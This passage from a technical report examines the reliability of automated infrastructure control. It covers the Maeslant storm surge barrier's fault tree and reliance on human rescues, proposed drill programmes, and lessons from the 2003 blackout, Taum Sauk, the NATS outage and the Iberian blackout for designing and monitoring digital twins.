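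| Lift | The cabin stops at a floor and the doors open | Yes | Nothing, until an engineer comes |
| Traffic signals | The lights flash amber | Mostly, at quiet junctions | Priority rules, and police at busy junctions |
| Drainage pumps | Water collects in the sewers | Only in dry weather | Fixed water-level rules at each station |
| Air traffic control | Aircraft keep flying | No | Controllers working by hand |
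| Storm surge barrier | The gates stay where they are | Only if no surge is coming | Staff who can complete the closure |

Engineers can sometimes build a safe state into the equipment. *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (Mooyaart, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes the Hollandsche IJssel barrier, which opened in 1958. Its gates hang above the water and can close by gravity, without outside electricity. The design included a second gate behind the first in case one failed, but it was not installed until 1976.

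Rotterdam's Maeslant barrier has floating gates, so it needs motors, pumps and a control system to close. No gate position is safe in all conditions. A storm surge can reach the city if the gates stay open, but closing them blocks one of the world's busiest ports and holds back Rhine water. In some storms the gates have to float up to release river water and then close again. Gates stuck halfway would obstruct ships without keeping out the sea.

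Mooyaart had a panel of five experts screen a checklist of possible improvements to the barrier. They rejected closing the barrier as a precaution whenever something malfunctions, because of "many technical and economical issues". They also rejected redesigning it so that a failure would leave it in a safe condition.

A service with no safe state needs a staffed fallback, with people who can reach the equipment in time and know how to run it. If the water becomes dangerous an hour after a failure and the engineer on call needs 90 minutes to arrive, the service has no fallback for that failure. Staff working by hand may also handle much less than the automatic system, as NATS found when its flight-planning software failed in 2023. The public body should work out how much of the service its staff can run by hand and which parts they will drop first.

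### How the Maeslant barrier closes

The Maeslant barrier stands on the New Waterway, the channel that connects Rotterdam to the North Sea. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch government agency for waterways, roads and flood defences, has operated it since 1997. The barrier protects about two million people. Its two gates, each 210 metres long and 22 metres high, normally lie in docks on opposite banks.

The barrier's decision system, known as BOS, combines live data with forecasts and sends commands to equipment, so it works much like a connected twin on the "action under supervision" rung. Nobody designed it under that name, and the digital twin that Delft researchers later built for the barrier was only a prototype. Waasdorp (2025), in *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, a master's thesis at Delft, sets out most of the closing sequence:

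1. Forecast. BOS collects weather forecasts, water levels and the status of the equipment.
2. Decide. BOS starts a closure if it predicts more than 3.0 metres at Rotterdam or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht, a city further inland. These heights are above NAP, the Dutch reference level, which is close to mean sea level.
3. Choose the moment. If the Rhine is carrying less than 6,000 cubic metres per second, the gates can close when the sea passes 2 metres. If it is carrying more, BOS waits for slack tide, when the current reverses, to leave more room behind the gates for river water.
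4. Prepare. The equipment jacks up the huge ball joints on which the gates turn, fills the docks with water and opens the dock doors.
5. Move. A second control system takes over, and motors push the floating gates into the channel. The system keeps adjusting the water inside the gates, known as ballast, to hold them steady.
6. Sink. The gates take in more water and settle lightly on a sill on the riverbed, so that they can rise again quickly if something unexpected happens.
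7. Reopen. When the water is level on both sides, pumps empty the gates, which float back to their docks.

According to Rijkswaterstaat's *Maeslant Barrier*, the process needs no human intervention in principle, but whenever flooding is expected, a team is on hand to monitor it and intervene manually if necessary.

This team has little reason to overrule a decision to leave the barrier open because the forecast might be slightly wrong. Mooyaart's model puts the typical forecast error at 0.2 metres, and Rotterdam's inner defences can withstand a water level of 3.6 metres. If BOS left the gates open on a forecast of 2.95 metres, the water would reach 3.6 metres only if the forecast were too low by more than three times the typical error. The team is more valuable when BOS correctly decides to close the barrier but the equipment fails to close it.

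The barrier therefore needs different override rules for completing a closure and for cancelling one. If a closure stalls, the operator should be able to continue it by hand without asking anyone. Cancelling a closure should require a second person, because a mistaken cancellation could flood the city, whereas an unnecessary closure mainly delays ships. The operator usually has time to consult, since moving the gates into position takes two and a half hours on average.

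Staff also need to be able to take over one function and leave the rest automatic. Rijkswaterstaat has added a backup way to control the ballast. Simplifying the equipment can remove such options. Mooyaart's experts noted that merging two of the barrier's systems would leave people with fewer ways to recover from a fault.

Restarting the software after a manual closure would be risky if it relied on the gates' last known position. It should first measure where the gates are and how much water each compartment holds. Staff must also be ready to reopen the barrier by hand, because river water keeps rising behind it.

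### Counting human rescues in the fault tree

The barrier's designers made closing fully automatic to avoid human error. Their contract allowed at most 1 failure in 1,000 attempts to close. As Mooyaart recounts, a new analysis in 2003 put the failure probability at about 1 in 10. The original analysis had estimated one failure probability for all the software, whereas the new one estimated a probability for each software task, and the probability for a single task exceeded the original estimate for all of them. The designers had also assumed a standard of safety management that Rijkswaterstaat had not put in place.

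Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could not reach 1 in 1,000. A study found that accepting 1 in 100 would require raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes, so the agency adopted 1 in 100, which is now the legal limit. To meet it, Rijkswaterstaat began to plan maintenance according to risk. It also had to rely on people, whom the system's designers had tried to keep out, and made recovery by staff a formal part of the closing procedure.

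The agency estimates the probability of failure with a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine to cause a large one. An AND gate means that several failures must occur together, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Software uses the tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that would stop the barrier from closing. For each combination, analysts then look for an action by staff that could still get the barrier closed. Where they find one, they multiply the probability of the combination by the probability that the action fails.

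The following example uses invented numbers.

| Failure | Probability per closure | Possible rescue | Chance that the rescue fails | Probability after rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software doesn't open a dock door | 0.040 | Open it from a panel at the dock | 0.1 | 0.0040 |
| Ballast control fails | 0.027 | Work the valves by hand | 0.1 | 0.0027 |
| A ball joint jams | 0.003 | None | – | 0.0030 |
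| Total | 0.070 | | | 0.0097 |

The total falls just below the legal limit of 0.01. If three in ten rescues failed instead of one in ten, it would be 0.023, more than twice the limit. As with the overflow gate and its float switch, the multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent. A power cut could cause both by stopping the ballast pumps and putting out the lights at the manual valves.

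Waasdorp gives the barrier's actual probability of non-closure before human rescue as 0.07. An earlier passage in the thesis has 0.7, which appears to be a misprint, because Waasdorp reports that adding an event with a probability of 0.05 to the tree raises the total to 0.12.

To get from 0.07 to the legal limit of 0.01, staff have to rescue this share of the closures that would otherwise fail:

1 − (0.01 ÷ 0.07) = 6/7, or about 86%

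The barrier complies with the law only if the team recovers from at least six in seven failures, and nobody has measured whether the team does. Some failures are impossible to recover from, so the team must recover from a larger share of the rest, about nine in ten in the invented example.

Mooyaart used a 2005 version of the fault tree, which gives a failure probability of 0.04 before human rescue, so staff would have to rescue three in four failures to comply. The two versions are about 20 years apart, and the difference may come from changes to the model as well as to the barrier. In both, compliance depends on people rescuing most of the closures that the machinery fails to complete.

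Mooyaart's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much these rescues reduce the risk of flooding. Without a barrier, the water at Rotterdam would pass the critical 3.6 metres about once in 100 years. With a barrier that fails to close 1 time in 100, this would happen about once in 10,000 years. Without human rescue, the barrier would fail to close 7 times in 100, and such a flood would happen about once in 1,400 years. *Economic optimization of coastal flood defence systems* (Mooyaart, Bakker and colleagues, 2023) reports that failure to close is the largest or second-largest flood risk in four of the five regions that Dutch storm surge barriers protect.

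### How good the evidence is

Waasdorp tried to estimate how much the result depends on training. The thesis takes its human error probabilities from THERP, a 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants. They range from 0.001, for a highly trained operator noticing something simple, to 0.6, for an untrained operator diagnosing a complex fault. Waasdorp matched them to tasks at the barrier, combined them with the probability of a machine failure, and drew 10,000 random values for each of three levels of training. The median probability of non-closure was 0.004 with highly trained staff, 0.01 with ordinary training and 0.09 with poor training.

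These figures can't show whether the barrier meets the legal limit, because Waasdorp assumed that it does and scaled all the results so that ordinary training gives 0.01. Only the comparison between training levels is a finding, and Waasdorp acknowledges that the method behind it is simple. The figure for poor training is also hard to reconcile with the fault tree, since 0.09 is higher than the 0.07 expected with no rescue. That could happen only if staff also spoiled closures that would have succeeded, which the method doesn't model. The scenarios are a good reason to investigate training, but they don't measure the effect of better training at this barrier.

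Rijkswaterstaat's Human Action Database holds reliability figures for the staff interventions the agency counts on. Waasdorp reports that nobody had checked these figures against measured performance or systematic tests either. The agency's model of human error and the thesis both take their probabilities from THERP, so agreement between them doesn't confirm either one. Experts told Waasdorp that the database takes too little account of stress, time pressure and the complexity of the work.

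The thesis also combines several uncertainties into a total failure probability of 0.31 to 0.39, but this range is not a sound estimate of the barrier's reliability. Waasdorp asked four experts how much various overlooked events would increase the risk, then combined their answers using a formula that counts the original 0.01 again for each event. The published results imply about 36 events, so the formula would give 0.30 even if none of them added any risk. Waasdorp cautions that the result is only illustrative.

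The barrier's compliance depends heavily on human rescues, the part of the calculation that is hardest to check. Waasdorp quotes the statutory assessment of 2022, which found that outsiders could not verify the analysis because of a "lack of transparency regarding underlying assumptions, input data, and modeling approach". Mooyaart cites the same assessment as reporting that Rijkswaterstaat's reliability experts think the analysis misses important failure modes and is too poor to validate. Mooyaart used the 2005 version partly because the current results were impossible to reproduce, but had to leave out the human rescues because they were in a separate database with no accompanying report.

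The two theses are not fully independent, because Alexander Bakker, who works for both Delft and Rijkswaterstaat, helped supervise both. They don't prove that the barrier breaks the law. Waasdorp notes that the agency's estimates for individual components tend to be pessimistic, so the equipment may be more reliable than the model suggests. But *The conincidence of severe storm tides and weather conditions* (Bakker, 2026), a conference abstract, concludes that the weather during severe storm tides can help or hinder a closure but generally makes it less reliable. Flood risk assessments typically leave this out.

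Real closures are too rare to provide an answer. Rijkswaterstaat dates the first to 2007, but MacErlean (2024), in *World's largest storm surge barrier closes for first time during storm*, describes the closure of 21 December 2023, during Storm Pia, as the first in a storm. Most likely, the gates also closed in a storm in 2007, but at a lower threshold that Rijkswaterstaat had set to try out the barrier, which would make the 2023 closure the first at the normal threshold of 3.0 metres. MacErlean does not mention the 2007 closure, and Rijkswaterstaat does not explain it.

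Even if both closures went perfectly, the record would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%, the 95% confidence limit given by the exact version of the 3/n rule. According to Waasdorp, the barrier has also never faced a storm as severe as the one it was designed for.

### Drills

The team can't wait for hundreds of storms to measure its reliability, but it can practise rescues. If staff completed 20 realistic rescues in a row, the same rule would support a success rate of at least six in seven. If one rescue failed, they would need 32 attempts in total to support the same rate. The drills would have to cover different faults and crews, because one crew repeating the same exercise would show only that it had learned that exercise. Staff who know a drill is coming will also do better than they would in a real emergency, so the drills would probably overstate the success rate.

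Practice is especially important because real closures are rare. Mooyaart's figures imply that the sea reaches 3.0 metres about once in 16 years, so an operator might see only two such closures in a career. The following programme is a suggestion for a barrier like this one and does not describe Rijkswaterstaat's own.

| What to rehearse | How often | What to time | How lost skill may show |
|---|---|---|---|
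| Controlling the ballast by hand while a gate floats in its dock | Monthly | From the alarm until the gate is steady | The gate overshoots and needs repeated corrections |
| Opening a dock door after the software fails | Monthly, with crews taking turns | From the alarm until the door is open | Staff have to look up steps they used to know |
| Calling in the full team without warning at night | Twice a year | From the call until the last post is filled | The same two people have to cover the difficult jobs |
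| Completing a stalled closure by hand, then reopening | Yearly, before the storm season | From the fault until the gates are on the sill, and from level water until they are back in the docks | Staff return control to the computer before the exercise is over |
| Restarting BOS after a manual closure | Yearly | From the decision to restart until normal operation | Staff accept the positions on the screen without checking the gates |

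Frequent drills also reveal faults in the fallback equipment. If a part can fail without anyone noticing, the average chance that it is out of order when needed is roughly:

½ × failures per year × years between tests

Suppose a manual control develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average. With yearly tests, the chance that it is broken when needed is ½ × 0.1 faults per year × 1 year, or 5%. With monthly tests it is about 0.4%. The team can fail at no more than one rescue in seven, or about 14%, so with yearly tests hidden faults would account for about a third of the allowed failures, before counting human error. Mooyaart's experts placed more frequent testing among their five best improvements and proposed testing one of the barrier's systems every month instead of every four months. They also suggested a test that doesn't interrupt shipping, in which the gates float and move a short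 distance inside their docks.

Each repair should end with a test of the equipment, including its manual controls. Waasdorp describes a water pump at the barrier that nobody tested properly after maintenance. Staff discovered the fault only when they needed the pump.

No formula predicts how quickly people lose a skill, so the team should adjust the interval between drills according to the results, and shorten it if crews get slower from one drill to the next. The minimum hours that American nuclear operators must work each quarter are a reasonable starting point for individual practice.

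A useful drill measures the whole rescue, including the time it takes to reach the equipment. Suppose the software stalls five hours before the water becomes dangerous. Moving the gates takes two and a half hours, which leaves 150 minutes for everything else. If the team needs 10 minutes to notice the fault, 45 to reach the other bank, 40 to diagnose the problem and 25 to take control, it has:

150 − (10 + 45 + 40 + 25) = 30 minutes of margin

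If the drill starts with the crew already beside the right panel, it will record only 75 minutes of work, and the margin will appear to be 75 minutes. Organisers should also report the slowest crew's time, since that crew may be on duty when the storm comes.

Many repairs would take too long to help during a storm. The 2005 fault tree used repair times of 5, 24 and 168 hours for three of the barrier's important systems. Crews therefore need to practise working around a broken part as well as fixing it. Starting the preparations sooner can give them more time, and Mooyaart's experts recommended jacking up the ball joints earlier in the sequence. They also recommended measuring actual repair times so that the model could use them.

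The average time can hide a loss of skill if one experienced person keeps solving the problems for the crew. The organisers should sometimes have that person stand aside to see whether the others can finish. They should also change the faults from year to year, because a crew can become quicker at a familiar exercise while losing the ability to diagnose a new problem.

A failed drill has to have consequences. The drainage department can suspend automatic control of the affected stations until its operators have retrained. Rijkswaterstaat can't postpone the storm season while a crew retrains, so if a crew fails in September, it needs to add qualified staff to that crew's shifts until the crew passes.

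## How connected twins fail and how the failure shows

An override or a manual fallback helps only if somebody notices in time that the twin is wrong. The best evidence on how such failures begin comes from official investigations, nearly all of which concern older control systems, such as alarm programs, level sensors and a flight-plan converter. The findings carry over to connected twins because twins also rely on sensors, backup computers, network links and a record of which equipment is in service, but they can't be used to estimate how often twins will fail. Twins also have weaknesses that older systems don't, though claims about these rest more on reasoning than on evidence.

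### A picture that no longer matches the system

A model can calculate correctly and still give a wrong result if nobody has recorded that a line, pipe or valve is out of service, as happened before the North American blackout of 14 August 2003. The investigators' *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that the affected area had 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand.

MISO, which coordinated the grid across much of the Midwest, used a state estimator, software that fits live measurements to a model of the network and works out the voltages and flows. It is the closest thing to a digital twin in any of these cases. The final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, describes how MISO lost the use of it for most of the afternoon:

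- 12:15 p.m. The estimator's results stopped matching the measurements. One power line was out of service, but the model still had it in service because nobody had set up the automatic link for its status.
- 1:00 p.m. An analyst corrected the line's status and got a good result. While looking for the fault, the analyst had switched off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes. The analyst forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch.
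- 2:40 p.m. Staff found the timer off and restarted it, but the estimator failed again. A second line, in a neighbouring coordinator's area, had tripped at 2:02, and its status had no automatic link either.
- 3:09 p.m. An operator mistakenly said that the second line was in service. An engineer spent the next 20 minutes looking for a solution on that basis.
- 4:04 p.m. The estimator was fully back in service, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

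Meanwhile, the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had lost its alarm software shortly after 2:14 p.m. Its control system kept collecting valid data, but the operators relied on alarms to direct their attention and took the silence to mean nothing was wrong. The failing computers paged the IT staff, who didn't warn the control room. From 3:05, FirstEnergy's main lines began to sag into trees and trip. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm software. By about 3:46, the blackout might have been prevented only by cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and it may already have been too late.

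The earliest sign was the mismatch at 12:15. FirstEnergy had another at 2:32, when a neighbouring utility called about a line that had tripped and reconnected, an event missing from FirstEnergy's log. The operators discounted such calls based on their outdated information. A control room should treat an outside report of an event missing from its log as evidence that the log may be faulty.

FirstEnergy's system also had no alarm to warn that its alarms had failed. A simple remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that the software sends every minute to a separate device, which sounds an alarm if the signal stops. A twin needs a heartbeat for each function, because a computer can keep running after one of its programs has stalled. FirstEnergy's IT staff restarted a server at 3:08 and saw all the expected processes running, but the alarm program was still frozen.

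MISO's estimator at least failed visibly, by producing no acceptable result. Designers of a twin may prefer software that always produces a result and fills gaps with forecasts. Such a twin should also display how far its result is from the measurements and how old those measurements are.

### A sensor that reads wrong

The Taum Sauk power plant in Missouri stores energy by pumping water into a reservoir on top of a mountain. In 2005 its software was set to stop the pumps when pressure sensors showed that the reservoir was nearly full. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) explains that the owner, AmerenUE, had installed the sensors in plastic pipes but had not anchored the pipes to the wall, because bolts would have pierced a new waterproof liner. The pipes came loose and bowed sideways, which lifted the sensors. With less water above them, the sensors read too low.

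AmerenUE knew about the problem. FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), from the US energy regulator, describes how staff found the bowed pipes in early October. They lowered the reading at which the last pump would stop by two feet, to an elevation of 1,594 feet, and left the repair until spring. By 14 December the sensors were reading about four feet too low, so the pump would not have stopped until the water reached:

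1,594 + 4 = 1,598 feet

The lowest part of the wall was at 1,597 feet. An operator stopped the last pump at 5:15 a.m., when the screen showed 1,593.7 feet, but water was already flowing over the wall. The overflow washed away the rock underneath, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. The flood destroyed a park superintendent's home, and the Association of State Dam Safety Officials reports that it injured five people.

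Two backup probes were meant to stop the pumps when water touched them. Both were higher than the lowest part of the wall, so the reservoir would overflow before either got wet. After some false alarms, staff had also changed the software so that the pumps would stop only if both probes stayed wet for 60 seconds. On the day of the overflow, the water probably reached only the lower probe. FERC calculates that if this probe alone had been able to stop the pumps after ten seconds, it would have reduced the overflow but not prevented it.

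The error had been visible the day before. A pressure gauge in the pipe between the reservoir and the power plant gave a level 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir's own sensors. That night both pumps ran for 20 minutes, and the reading rose by one foot. The pumps normally raised the water a foot in about eight minutes, so the reading should have risen by about 2.5 feet. The software stored these numbers but had no alarm for an implausible rate of change.

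An alarm on the difference between the two gauges would have needed careful design, because the gauge in the pipe was less precise and useful only when the pumps were off, and the difference varied with the season. A fixed threshold might have caused false alarms in summer, and staff might then have disabled the alarm, as they had weakened the probes. Checking the pumping rate would have been simpler. But another alarm may not have been enough, since the company already knew the sensors had moved. According to Water Power Magazine, staff at Missouri's utility regulator called the breach "entirely avoidable" because the company had known for over two months that the sensors were unreliable. A rule that stopped automatic pumping until someone fixed the sensors would have prevented the flood.

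### Comparing predicted and measured flow

A twin is well suited to catching bad sensors, because it continually predicts what each instrument should read. Comparing these predictions with independent measurements is called reconciliation. Suppose the drainage twin has a rain gauge for a district of 3 square kilometres, where 60% of the rain runs off into the sewers. The gauge freezes at 4 millimetres an hour just as the rain increases to 20. The real runoff is:

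0.020 m × 3,000,000 m² × 0.6 = 36,000 m³ per hour = 10 m³ per second

The twin calculates:

0.004 m × 3,000,000 m² × 0.6 = 7,200 m³ per hour = 2 m³ per second

The frozen gauge therefore leaves 8 cubic metres of water a second uncounted, or 2,400 cubic metres in each five-minute update, nearly enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool, so the twin keeps the pumps running slowly. Its checks for late, missing or impossible data find nothing wrong, because the readings arrive on time and 4 millimetres an hour is ordinary rain.

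A flow meter in the main sewer exposes the error, with some delay while the water travels through the pipes:

| Minutes after the rain increases | Predicted flow (m³/s) | Measured flow (m³/s) | Difference (m³/s) | Runoff missed so far (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4,800 |
| 15 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 7,200 |

If the alarm sounds when the difference exceeds 2 cubic metres a second in two consecutive updates, it will sound at minute 15. An alarm that needed only one would sound five minutes earlier but would also react to brief disturbances at the meter. With 24 stations and 288 updates a day, the twin makes 6,912 comparisons daily. If 1 in 1,000 normal comparisons exceeded the threshold by chance, the operator would get about seven false alarms a day. Requiring two in a row would cut this to about one every 145 days if successive errors were independent.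 Successive errors are usually related, so the real rate would lie between these two figures.

The alarm doesn't identify the fault, which could be in the gauge, the meter or the model. Calculating the maximum possible runoff narrows it down. Even if all the rain ran off, 4 millimetres an hour over this district would produce only 3.3 cubic metres a second. The gauge and a meter reading of 10 cubic metres a second can't both be right unless water is entering from somewhere else. The operator can then check a neighbouring gauge, the weather radar or the levels at the pumping stations. Meanwhile, the stations should return to their fixed water-level rules, which don't use the rain gauge.

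Automatic tuning could hide this error in some twins. Engineers often let software continuously adjust a model to fit the latest measurements. To match the measured flow by changing runoff alone, the software would have to raise it from 60% of the rain to 300%, which a sensible limit would block. But the software might instead add groundwater leakage into the sewers to the model. The predicted and measured flows would then agree, and the alarm would not sound until the rain changed and the forecast went wrong. The twin should therefore record how much it has adjusted each part of the model and raise an alarm when an adjustment is unusually large.

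### One fault in both the main system and the backup

A second copy of a program protects against a broken computer but offers little protection against a mistake in the program, because both copies respond to the same input in the same way. On 28 August 2023, the automatic processing of flight plans at NATS stopped because both copies failed in the same way. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the CAA, the UK's aviation regulator, traces the failure to the plan for one flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

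The software had to find where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. It found the entry point, but the points nearest the exit were missing from the airline's original plan, so it moved along the route to one with the code DVL. This was Deauville, in France, but the DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake, in North Dakota. The software matched the two, calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it, and shut down to avoid passing false data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too, and the whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

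Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand. They could process about 60 an hour, compared with about 800 in a normal busy period. The failure caused no safety incidents, but it affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the CAA estimates that it probably cost £75 million to £100 million.

NATS reports that automatic processing stopped at 8:32 a.m. and was fully restored at 2:32 p.m. The software's log recorded the shutdown but not which flight plan had caused it. The manufacturer had also left out logic that NATS had required and that would have dealt with the problem. NATS had not tested this combination of features, and it argues that nobody can test every combination.

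The software had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without causing a delay. That record supports a failure rate below about 1 in 5 million under the 3/n rule used in testing before release. At roughly 3 million plans a year, there could still be a failure every 20 months. A system that handles so many inputs will eventually receive very rare ones, so its designers need to limit the damage a single bad input can do.

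They can have the software record the identity of each input before processing it. If the main system stops, the backup can set aside the input that was being processed for a person and continue with the rest. FirstEnergy's backup had a similar weakness in 2003. The alarm program moved to the second server while still stalled, and that server failed 13 minutes later. When a backup stops soon after the main system, staff should suspect a shared cause and avoid restarting either one with the same data. For the drainage twin, a second copy is useful if a computer breaks, but the fixed rules at each station are the more dependable fallback because they run on different software and need far less data.

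### Events faster than people

In the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, the grid collapsed before staff could finish switching equipment by hand. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) lists three large losses of generation in south-western Spain, totalling 2,010 megawatts in 20 seconds: 355 megawatts at 12:32:57, 727 at 12:33:16 and 928 a second later. Each loss raised the voltage, which caused more generators to disconnect. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some areas waited up to 16 hours for power.

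The slow part of the event began much earlier, with the first significant voltage swings at 10:30. Grid operators later calmed oscillations in the power flows, but their measures also raised the voltage, which stayed within its limits. Power Magazine adds that staff had disconnected some shunt reactors only minutes before the collapse, while the voltage was low. That was reasonable at the time, but it made those reactors unavailable when the voltage rose.

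Voltage can swing without serious consequence, so it would be unfair to say that the operators had two hours' warning of a blackout. Such an early sign can justify small preparations even when it can't justify drastic action. For example, when the drainage twin's forecasts begin to change sharply from one update to the next, the city can call in its second operator and empty its storage tanks. In the final seconds before a failure, it has to rely on automatic protection that engineers have already tested. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* concludes that many factors interacted, and that the technology for the recommended remedies already exists.

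The generators' automatic protection also made the blackout worse. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid. Each plant that disconnected protected its own equipment but pushed the voltage higher for the others. A drainage twin could cause something similar if it failed and all 24 stations returned to their fixed rules at once. If each station started pumping 0.5 cubic metres a second, the combined 12 cubic metres a second might be more than the treatment works could take. The city can set each station to start pumping at a slightly different water level, which spreads out the flow without a central computer. Engineers should test this by disconnecting every station together, because testing one station would not reveal the problem.

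### Intrusion

In April 2025 intruders opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, through a control panel connected to the internet. About 500 litres of water a second flowed out for roughly four hours before staff noticed. Nobody was hurt, because the river could carry far more water. Norway's police security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. News reports suggested that the intruders got in because of a weak password.

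The case did not involve a twin, but it shows how an intrusion can go unnoticed when the equipment works normally. The first sign was a valve that moved without an order from staff. A separate device could have caught this within minutes by comparing each movement with the log of authorised commands.

An intruder who reached a connected twin could feed it a false water level. The twin could then send a harmful command itself, and the log would show that the command came from an authorised source. Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza (2026), in *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems*, note that ordinary attacks do more harm to twins because twins depend on a continuous flow of trustworthy data. They also warn that intruders can use one poorly protected sensor to reach the rest of a system. Reconciliation helps against false data too, as long as the intruder can't alter both measurements the software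 compares.

In December 2025, CISA and partners including Australia's cybersecurity agency published guidance on AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance has four principles: understand the risks of AI, decide whether a particular use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. It covers ordinary failures as well as attacks, and the risks it describes include manipulated data, model drift, overloaded operators and lost skills.

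The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving outside software a permanent way back in. A digital shadow can work this way, but a connected twin needs a return path for its commands. The city can restrict that path by having the separate controller that enforces the operating envelope accept only a station number and a pump speed from the twin. An intruder who took over the twin could then choose bad speeds within the limits but could not install software or change the limits.

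The agencies also advise against using large language models to make safety decisions in operational technology. Tian and colleagues' sewer agents, which started pumps before simulated storms, would be a borderline case, because starting a pump early seems to be an efficiency measure but a wrong decision could flood a street.

### Drift after physical changes

A twin drifts when its model isn't updated to match changes in the real system. Hendron and colleagues report that the top of the wall at Taum Sauk was at 1,599 feet when new, but the rock beneath it settled by one to two feet over the years. The top of the wall next to the backup probes was at 1,598 feet, which was above the probes, but the lowest section elsewhere was below them. AmerenUE had the correct height from a November 2004 survey of that section but didn't use it to set the probes.

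Drift is hard to see in any single event. Suppose a worn pump makes the drainage twin's forecasts 3 centimetres too low in every storm. The acceptance threshold is 10 centimetres, so no storm triggers an alarm. Engineers can add up the errors instead, using a method called a cumulative sum:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + eₙ − 1)

Here eₙ is the measured level minus the forecast in storm n, in centimetres, and the 1 allows for ordinary variation. Positive and negative errors tend to cancel out. With the worn pump, the sum grows by 2 in each storm and passes a limit of 10 in the sixth. At 60 rain events a year, that takes about five weeks. A second sum, with the sign of the error reversed, detects forecasts that are too high.

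Replacing a pump or sealing a pipe should trigger a model update the same day, without waiting for the errors to add up. The maintenance crew can't close the work order until the model manager has confirmed the change. In the meantime the affected station runs on its fixed rules.

A model that keeps learning can also change while the pipes stay the same, and Lam and colleagues warn that such changes may go unnoticed. To catch them, the city can run the same 20 past storms through the model every week. If the forecasts for those storms change, the model has changed, and somebody should be able to explain why.

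### Checking an action against the same wrong model

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* describes a design in which software agents propose actions and a digital twin simulates them before equipment carries them out. The simulation can catch a proposal that would overload a pump, but not an error that the agents and the twin share.

Suppose the drainage model includes a relief pipe that a contractor sealed last year. The twin proposes running a pump faster because, in the model, the relief pipe takes the extra water. The safety check simulates the higher speed on the same model, so it repeats the error, and the operator sees a message that the action has passed. If 1 in 100 proposals depended on an error of this kind, an independent check that caught nine in ten of them would let through 1 in 1,000 proposals with such an error, while a check against the same model would still let through 1 in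 100.

This mechanism follows from the design, but no well-documented accident shows how often it occurs. A check that almost never rejects anything is a possible warning sign, although a very good proposer would produce the same pattern. The results of approved actions are better evidence. The twin can raise the pump speed by 5 percentage points, compare the real water level with the forecast at the next update, and continue only if they agree. For larger actions, the city needs a checker that uses different data, such as a simple calculation from meter readings of how much water has entered and left the area.

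### Control that changes the training data

Once a twin controls equipment, its actions affect the data that engineers later use to retrain it. Suppose heavy storms used to raise the water in a sewer to 2.4 metres, but now raise it to only 1.6 metres because the twin starts the pumps early. After a year, the contractor retrains the model on recent data. If the new model forecasts levels from rainfall alone, it will predict 1.6 metres for a heavy storm even without early pumping. The twin will then save electricity by not starting the pumps early, and the next heavy storm will raise the water to 2.4 metres again.

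Ordinary tests can miss this because the new model fits the past year's data well. The error appears when engineers replay storms from before the twin took control, so the city should never discard those records. The training data should also include what the pumps did and when, so that the model can separate the effect of rain from the effect of pumping. This may not be enough if the pumps always start early before heavy rain, because the data would not show what happens when they start later. Engineers can collect that data by varying the starting time in small storms at stations with spare capacity.

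### An objective that omits a harm

A twin may meet its objective and still cause damage that its designers left out of that objective. Suppose the drainage twin is set to minimise street flooding and electricity use. Sending water downstream as fast as possible reduces both, so the twin does this, and a village below the city begins to flood. The village isn't in the model, so the twin's performance score rises as the harm increases. The first sign would probably be a complaint, and staff who trust the score may dismiss it.

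The NATS shutdown partly fits this pattern. The software's designers wanted to keep false data away from controllers, and it did that. But it stopped processing all flight plans because one was faulty. Setting that plan aside might have protected controllers just as well without disrupting the other flights. In Spain, the measures against oscillations worked but made the voltage problem worse.

Adding every possible harm to the objective isn't practical, and the designers would still have to decide how much flooding in the village was worth a given saving in the city. It is safer to set firm limits for serious harms, such as a maximum flow past the village, and to keep measuring some things the twin doesn't optimize. The city should choose these measures with the people who might be harmed, because they are more likely to know what the designers have missed.

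### Linked twins that pass errors on

MISO's state estimator failed in 2003 partly because of a line in another coordinator's area, which shows that a model can depend on equipment its owner doesn't control. Linking twins can supply information about that equipment, but it can also spread mistakes. If the drainage twin's rain gauge freezes, the twin may send a low flow forecast to a river twin, which then predicts a low river and passes that prediction to a traffic twin, which keeps the underpass open. Staff in three control rooms would see forecasts that agreed, although all three depended on the same broken gauge.

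Each forecast should therefore include its time, its original source and a label of good, doubtful or invalid. When the drainage operator marks the gauge as faulty, the river and traffic twins should automatically update the labels on their own forecasts. An operator who sees several twins agree can then check whether they used separate measurements.

Owners of linked twins need a joint agreement, just as agencies that share one model do. *Industry workshop reports set out next steps for transport digital twins*, from the UK research centre TransiT, recommends that owners agree on responsibilities and technical arrangements before a crisis. The recommendation comes from industry workshops, so it is expert opinion rather than evidence from failures. The 2003 blackout supports this advice, because the MISO operator had to telephone the neighbouring coordinator to find out whether the second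 line was working.

### Warning signs and who acts

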